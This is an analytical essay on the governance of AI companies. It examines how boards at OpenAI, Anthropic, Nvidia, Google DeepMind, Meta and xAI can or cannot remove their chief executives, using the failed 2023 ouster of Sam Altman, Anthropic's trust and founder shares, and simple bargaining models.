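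Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang six days later. The company said that discussions with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour, and that input from senior US government officials had made them confident there was no risk to national security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday. President Trump took credit for persuading the board.

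Governance experts disagreed sharply about the board's decision to re-hire Jensen Huang, as Kahn (2026) found in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*. Tian (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* that Yale's Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who has studied boards for five decades, had never seen a weaker one. Experts quoted by Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* thought the directors would now be nearly powerless to hold him to account. Fried (2026) defends the reversal in *Harvard Law professor*, arguing that governance should promote shareholder value and that "the results speak for themselves".

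Fried has a strong case if shareholder value is the only test. If investors think a company is worth a third more with its chief executive than without him, the directors need a very good reason to part with him. But you can't tell from a share price whether Huang broke the code of conduct or was candid about it. At a company with a safety mandate, a jump in the share price would be even less useful, because investors might also welcome the return of someone who cut corners.

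The more basic problem is that Nvidia's directors made two decisions about Huang before their own investigation had finished. They accepted his resignation two days after hiring the lawyers, and took him back while the lawyers were still working. If the investigation clears him, the board will have lost him for eleven days unnecessarily. If it doesn't, the directors will have to consider removing him again after declaring "every confidence" in him. Putting him on paid leave until the lawyers reported would have committed them to much less. Nvidia did at least attach some safeguards to his return, including a national security committee of independent directors and a new chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee.

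### The case for acting without warning

Warnings are for conduct that might change. If a board has proof that its chief executive stole money or falsified a safety test, it has no reason to wait, and if it only gave a warning, everyone else at the company would learn that they could commit such an offence once and keep their jobs.

A warning can also give a chief executive the chance to destroy the case against them. Chief executives can usually get into the company's systems or pressure someone who can. They can delete messages, agree on a story with colleagues and find out who has been talking to the board. The witnesses work for them, and a warning that names specific incidents often reveals who reported them. If the chief executive then ruins a witness's career, the board may not be able to repair it, even if it removes the chief executive.

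OpenAI's directors had another good reason not to warn Altman. They said he would defeat them if they did, and what happened after the announcement largely supports that prediction. They could remove him only if all four directors other than him and Greg Brockman held firm, and Sutskever changed sides within three days of the announcement. Altman and Brockman also needed only two more votes to remove Helen Toner from the board, which Sutskever had at one point supported. If Altman had heard of the plan in October, he could have called on staff and investors before the vote and might have prevented it.

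However, a board can guard against most of these dangers without hiding its concerns from the chief executive for weeks. Lawyers can copy the messages in the morning, before the board gives its warning that afternoon. Paid leave, with an order not to contact witnesses, reduces the risk of retaliation. Only the fear of defeat is a reason for secrecy right up to the vote, and that secrecy protects the board only until it announces the decision. The board then needs supporters, whom it couldn't seek while keeping its plans secret.

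This can be put as a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that a warned chief executive really changes, w the chance that a later removal would hold if they don't, and s the chance that a surprise removal would hold. If the directors would be equally happy with a reformed chief executive or a new one, they should give a warning when

q + (1 − q) × w > s.

A director as pessimistic as Toner might have put q at 5% and w at 20%, which makes the left side 24%. Sutskever expected employees not to feel strongly either way, so he may have put s at around 80%, and on those numbers surprise is clearly the better choice. The pessimism about Altman may have been justified, but the damaging mistake was overestimating s. Secrecy contributed to that mistake, because directors who consult almost nobody can't find out how people will react.

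Timing also matters. In the invented example, if the board had given its warning a year earlier, before everyone's positions hardened, q might have been 30%, which would make the left side 44%.

### Whether a better process would have kept Altman out

If the board had warned Altman in the last few weeks before his dismissal, the attempt to remove him would probably have ended sooner. The warning might still have led to a better settlement, such as new independent directors and strict reporting rules, without the weekend in which the company nearly collapsed.

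The board had a better opportunity to set a written rule after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It was larger then and had no majority for removing Altman, but it didn't need one to require that he tell directors about launches in advance. The rule would have kept directors better informed or, if he had broken it, given them a written standard and a dated breach by the autumn of 2023. That would have been much easier to explain to 770 employees than a pattern of behaviour.

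The board could also have investigated more fully, although every interview would have risked a leak. A fuller inquiry would have tested the second-hand claims in Sutskever's memo and might have changed the directors' minds. WilmerHale later concluded that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman but didn't have to.

The easiest thing the board could have done better was explain its decision. It kept quiet mainly to protect Murati, but it could have mentioned the ChatGPT launch and the OpenAI Startup Fund, the examples Toner gave on a podcast six months later, without using Murati's evidence. If Satya Nadella had heard them on the Friday, he could not have said that the board had told him nothing specific. Some employees might have hesitated before signing the letter.

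Probably too few of them would have. The share sale and Microsoft's job offer were just as valuable whatever Altman had done. When Toner made her accusations public in May 2024, no comparable revolt against Altman followed. The crisis was over by then and staff had little reason to reopen it, so this is only weak evidence that the facts alone would not have turned them against him in November 2023.

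Murati's support would have mattered more than any statement. If she had used her position in charge on Friday evening to tell colleagues that the directors were right and that she had given them some of the evidence, the weekend could have gone very differently. But she says she wanted Altman to stay. If the directors had asked her beforehand whether she would defend his dismissal, they would probably have learned that she wouldn't. Careful directors would then have postponed the removal or looked for another successor.

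The reversal is therefore much better evidence about how the board carried out its decision than about whether Altman deserved to go. Foley & Lardner come close to confusing the two when they infer from his quick return that the directors should have given more weight to the money he brought in. His return shows that many people wanted him back, but they could have been wrong about him, and most had no way of knowing how he had treated the board.

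Still, directors need to plan how they will carry out a removal before they vote on it. After the failed removal at OpenAI, three of the four directors who had voted for it left the board, and the chief executive they distrusted then helped to choose their replacements. If directors think a removal has only a one in ten chance of succeeding, they should weigh these consequences before they vote, even when they are sure that the chief executive ought to go.

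## When the chief executive is stronger than the board

In June 2023 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, and he was back within a week. Hardly anyone disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make the dismissal last because the people OpenAI needed in order to operate preferred to follow Altman.

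### Where a chief executive's power comes from

A chief executive with no votes can still be hard to remove if the staff own shares. Suppose an engineer has a stake worth $5 million and expects it to fall by 40% if the chief executive leaves. The dismissal would cost her $2 million, whatever the chief executive had done. Even an engineer who would happily work for a successor has a reason to leave if she thinks her colleagues will, because an AI company without its researchers is worth very little. At OpenAI, the dismissal endangered a large sale of employees' shares, and about 97% of staff signed the letter threatening to leave. Some signed out of loyalty or anger, and nobody can say how much the money mattered.

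A threat to resign carries more weight if the staff have somewhere to go. AI researchers need enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can offer, and several of those companies also invest in AI developers. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have continued similar work.

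Voting control is a chief executive's simplest source of power over a board. A founder who holds most of the shareholder votes can replace directors who oppose them, so directors rarely do. Sam Altman had no such control at OpenAI in 2023, only his own vote as a director, but he still returned as chief executive days after the board removed him.

A chief executive may have helped to choose the directors. *Co-opted Boards* (2014), by the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, found that a board was less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results when more of its directors had joined after the chief executive took office. This held even if those directors counted as independent. OpenAI's directors could outvote Altman in 2023 partly because three seats that could have gone to his allies were empty. After they removed him, he made a new board a condition of his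 return.

### Why success leads to weaker boards

A chief executive can win a friendlier board without any director behaving badly. The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explain how in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, and everyone learns from the company's profits. The board and the chief executive then bargain over pay and who will sit on the board. The new board decides how hard to look for more evidence of the chief executive's ability, and appoints someone else if the evidence is bad enough.

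The model assumes that directors want the company to do well but find monitoring a burden, and that directors with ties to the chief executive monitor less. The chief executive wants to keep the job and so prefers directors who won't monitor too closely. If the board and the chief executive can't agree, the board can hire a replacement of average ability.

Good profits help the chief executive in two ways. The board has more to lose if the chief executive leaves, and it gains less from monitoring, because further evidence is unlikely to change its mind. A simplified version of the mathematics shows how quickly that gain shrinks. Let m be the directors' estimate of how much more the chief executive is worth to the company than a replacement, and let σ be the typical amount by which further checking would change that estimate. If the changes follow a normal distribution, checking is worth

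σ × φ(m/σ) − m × [1 − Φ(m/σ)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The table uses a σ of $100 million.

| Estimated advantage over a replacement | Chance that checking leads to dismissal | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $40 million |
| $100 million | 16% | $8 million |
| $200 million | 2% | $0.8 million |

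A board that thinks its chief executive is worth $200 million more than a replacement loses less than $1 million by agreeing not to monitor the chief executive, so it agrees in order to keep them. Hermalin and Weisbach therefore predict that boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays. They also predict that after poor results, the board either dismisses the chief executive or becomes more independent. Their 1988 study of American companies had found that outside directors tended to join after bad years.

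The model has only two bargaining parties, so it leaves out the staff and investors who decided the outcome at OpenAI, though they are fairly easy to add. Suppose a chief executive is no better than a replacement, but researchers worth $200 million to the company would leave with them. Dismissal would then cost the company $200 million, which gives this chief executive the same bargaining power as one who is worth $200 million more than a replacement but whom nobody would follow.

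A safety mandate creates a worse problem, because profits are almost no evidence of how careful a chief executive is. Commercial success gives the chief executive more power to demand less scrutiny from the board, but directors who give way because the business is doing well are giving up safety checks that are as valuable as before.

Altman's return only partly fits the model. His success helped him get a new board, but its three members were all outsiders, whereas half of the old board had been executives. The new board was more independent by the usual tests, but those tests don't measure whether directors feel able to dismiss a chief executive who has just defeated their predecessors.

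### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares in the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft held about 27%, but the Foundation's control doesn't depend on its stake. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted, it appoints and can remove the company's directors.

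That creates two ways to remove Altman. The company's board can dismiss him, and if it refuses, the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors with people who will. But most directors sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and in July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The Foundation could therefore overrule a decision by the company's directors to keep Altman only if several of those same directors changed their minds.

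At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both organisations. Molo asked whether Altman could fire himself if he stepped out of line. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman resisted the question for a while, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

The question was slightly unfair, because the directors have the power to dismiss Altman. But he manages the Foundation's staff, whom its directors would naturally ask for help in judging the company's chief executive. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required some separation between the boards but let one person run both organisations.

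Their other conditions make it easier to restrain Altman than to remove him. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions gives them a good legal answer to investors who complain about a dismissal, but it doesn't help them keep employees who want to leave. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release without finding a new chief executive or winning over the staff. That power may be more useful to directors who doubt they could win a fight over Altman's job.

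Vélez and Vince have experience answering to strict regulators, which should help. They also have demanding full-time jobs, and Dina interprets their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. A listing might make directors more afraid to dismiss the chief executive, because the share price would immediately show what investors thought of a dismissal, as it did at Nvidia. But it would also strengthen the board's position, because employees could sell shares whenever they liked, so fewer of them would have most of their wealth depending on the chief executive keeping his job.

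### Anthropic's trust

Before he joined the Foundation's board, Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is Anthropic's attempt to make its directors answer to people with no financial stake in the company. It is a purpose trust, meaning that the trustees must pursue a stated goal, in this case the public benefit in the company's charter, instead of serving particular beneficiaries.

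The trustees hold one special share that lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, citing the company's prospectus, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. So they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would first ask their four directors to do it and, if those directors refused, replace them with others who agreed.

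In practice the trust has been slow to use its majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month. His seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. He would have lost that deciding vote on matters where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal. But the trust's directors could not have counted on winning other disputes with him.

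Anthropic's charter changed again when the company went public in November. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, the trust now needs extra approval to fill one of its four board seats. It can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

The trust's independence also depends on who picks the trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The chief executive can't veto a candidate, but he gets an early chance to object to someone who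 might one day want him removed.

Only one of the original trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was vacant. In January, Anthropic (2026) had announced another trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer listed by October.

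These are distinguished people, and Bernanke in particular has made unpopular decisions under pressure. None of them is an AI safety researcher, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The criticism is fair, though trustees can ask for advice. They also have a broad right to request information from the company, but it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

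### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic gave stockholders a way to override the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the board, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and justified it by saying that the trust was an experiment. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

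Anthropic did not publish the percentages at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell how secure the trust was. Days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed.

Anthropic's listing gave its seven co-founders much more voting power. They jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The share lets them elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Amodei doesn't control it alone, and if a majority of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share has no fixed end date, but the founders lose it if fewer than three of them remain for 90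 days. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, which matters much less while the founders agree.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Non-founder employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on a few specified matters and no right to profits.

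The trust is safe from Amodei acting alone and from outside investors who want faster profits, but much less safe from founders and employees acting together, which is roughly the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive and explained it badly, his supporters might not need to threaten to leave, because they could try to overturn the trust by vote.

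Anthropic has kept its suppliers out of these votes. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, and seven technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Zinner reports that their new shares carry no vote on general matters, and neither do Amazon's. But suppliers also have contractual rights, and according to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A board that removed its chief executive, or delayed a model for safety reasons, could miss such targets and lose money it was relying on. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

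### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic each answer to a board with some duty to put safety first. At three other large developers, the head of AI answers to a more senior executive or to directors whom a founder can replace.

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, a division of Google, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai could dismiss Hassabis without a board vote, though colleagues could follow a popular head of research out of the company. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which includes Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The two hold about half the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

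Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions his super-voting shares, which give him about 60% of the votes. Open MIC, an investor group, estimates that roughly two-thirds of outside shareholders voted for an independent chair in 2019, but the proposal failed. Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can then vote them off the board.

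Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, so whoever runs the AI division reports to him. He also holds most of SpaceX's votes, which lets him replace the directors he reports to.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its head | Who chooses those people | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The Foundation's board | Most directors sit on both boards |
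| Anthropic | The board | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive | Alphabet's board | Very little, but no separate board supervises DeepMind |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | He can replace the directors |
| xAI | Musk | Musk, through his votes at SpaceX | Nobody can remove Musk without his consent |

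The table covers only legal powers. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman in 2023, and a table drawn up that October would have made them look like the strongest board in the industry.

### Remedies

Separating the roles of chair and chief executive has almost no downside, but OpenAI had already done so in 2023. Its chair, Greg Brockman, was a close ally of Altman who also worked for him, so the directors had to plan Altman's dismissal without Brockman's knowledge. Anthropic's chair is also a senior manager, and is the chief executive's sister. Even an independent chair can't stop staff from leaving.

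A board also needs its own lawyers and staff, with a budget that the chief executive can't cut. Five analysts at $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, a small sum for any leading developer. They could check what managers say, keep the evidence in order and draft a removal plan well in advance. OpenAI's directors had lawyers in 2023, but lawyers are better at confirming that a board can dismiss someone than at predicting how 770 employees will react. The board also needed someone who knew the staff and someone who could talk to investors.

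Keeping a successor ready probably does more than either, because it makes the chief executive easier to replace. In the earlier example, a chief executive with a $200 million advantage over an average replacement could bargain away almost all monitoring. If the board has prepared a successor worth $100 million more than that average replacement, the advantage falls to $100 million, and monitoring is worth $8 million instead of $0.8 million.

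The best candidates to replace a chief executive usually work for that chief executive, who can sideline anyone who looks like a rival. The board could require the chief executive to hand over to a different deputy for two or three weeks every year. Staff, investors and suppliers would get used to the idea that someone else can run the company. Directors should also ask each candidate in private, every year, whether they would take over after a dismissal, and should treat a vague answer as a no.

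Boards can tell investors in advance what they expect of the chief executive. OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit company to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that its mission came before profit. They still pressed for Altman's return, perhaps because the warning was general and nobody had told them what conduct would get him dismissed. A board could state more specifically that it will dismiss a chief executive who knowingly misleads the directors about a safety review. Investors could still object to the dismissal, but they couldn't claim that they didn't know the rule.

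A major supplier could also promise not to recruit the developer's staff for six months after a change of chief executive, which would remove their easiest way to leave. However, California courts are hostile to agreements that limit where people can work, and competition authorities dislike such agreements between companies. The promise might not survive a legal challenge, and it would penalise employees who had done nothing wrong. A promise to keep supplying computing power whoever is in charge would be easier to defend.

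Outside enforcement is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on the directors' willingness to confront the chief executive. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to the terms of its restructuring. At Anthropic, stockholders with $2 million of shares can sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. That is about 24,100 shares at the listing price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which many investors could afford. But few of these lawsuits are likely to succeed, because directors have a legal safe harbour.

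American bank regulators can remove a bank's executives for serious misconduct. No regulator has a comparable power over AI developers. Such a power would help when a chief executive had gained control of the board, but a government could also use it against a chief executive who had refused to do something improper. The same government may also press a board to reinstate a chief executive, as when President Trump took credit for persuading Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. If legislators create a removal power, they should limit it to conduct that an independent court can verify, such as falsifying a safety test.

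These measures would have little effect at Meta or SpaceX, where the chief executive can choose a new board. Directors there can resign publicly and say why, and outsiders can enforce the law, but otherwise the main safeguard is the chief executive's own judgement.

### The case for a strong chief executive

Many investors and founders think the chief executive should be stronger than the board. Founders often know the technology better than their directors, have most of their wealth in the company and expect to still be there in ten years. They can accept several bad quarters for something outsiders don't yet understand. A director who attends six meetings a year may misjudge such a founder.

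Some evidence favors founder control. Lichtenberg reports figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares, which usually means that founders keep control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class.

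But this doesn't show that founder control caused the better results. Investors are more willing to give up votes to own shares in an exceptional company, so such companies can more easily list on those terms. Three years is also a short time to judge an argument about long-term decisions. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal voting rights start out with higher valuations than similar companies, but that the advantage fades as they age. A founder who was right about the original product may be wrong about the next one while remaining just as hard to remove.

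Boards also make mistakes, as those of Hewlett-Packard, Nvidia and OpenAI did. Anyone who proposes stronger boards has to accept that they will sometimes remove a chief executive who should have stayed.

For an AI developer, safety is a better argument for founder control than share returns, because shareholders may want a dangerous model on sale sooner than the founder does. When Anthropic put off training its next model, founder control favored safety, since the new shareholders had no way to punish Amodei for the delay. A board elected by those shareholders might have been less patient.

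The votes that let Amodei delay a model would also protect him if he rushed one, and so would his staff's loyalty. Share returns can't show whether that risk is acceptable, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

A company can protect its founders from shareholders without protecting them from everyone. Anthropic's trust is the most serious attempt at this so far, because its trustees have nothing to gain from an early release and can replace the directors they chose. The trustees would be stronger if they kept all four of their seats filled, if they could fill each one without anyone else's approval, and if founders and employees had to wait, say, six months before overruling them. That delay would give anger over a dismissal time to cool and everyone time to read the board's reasons.
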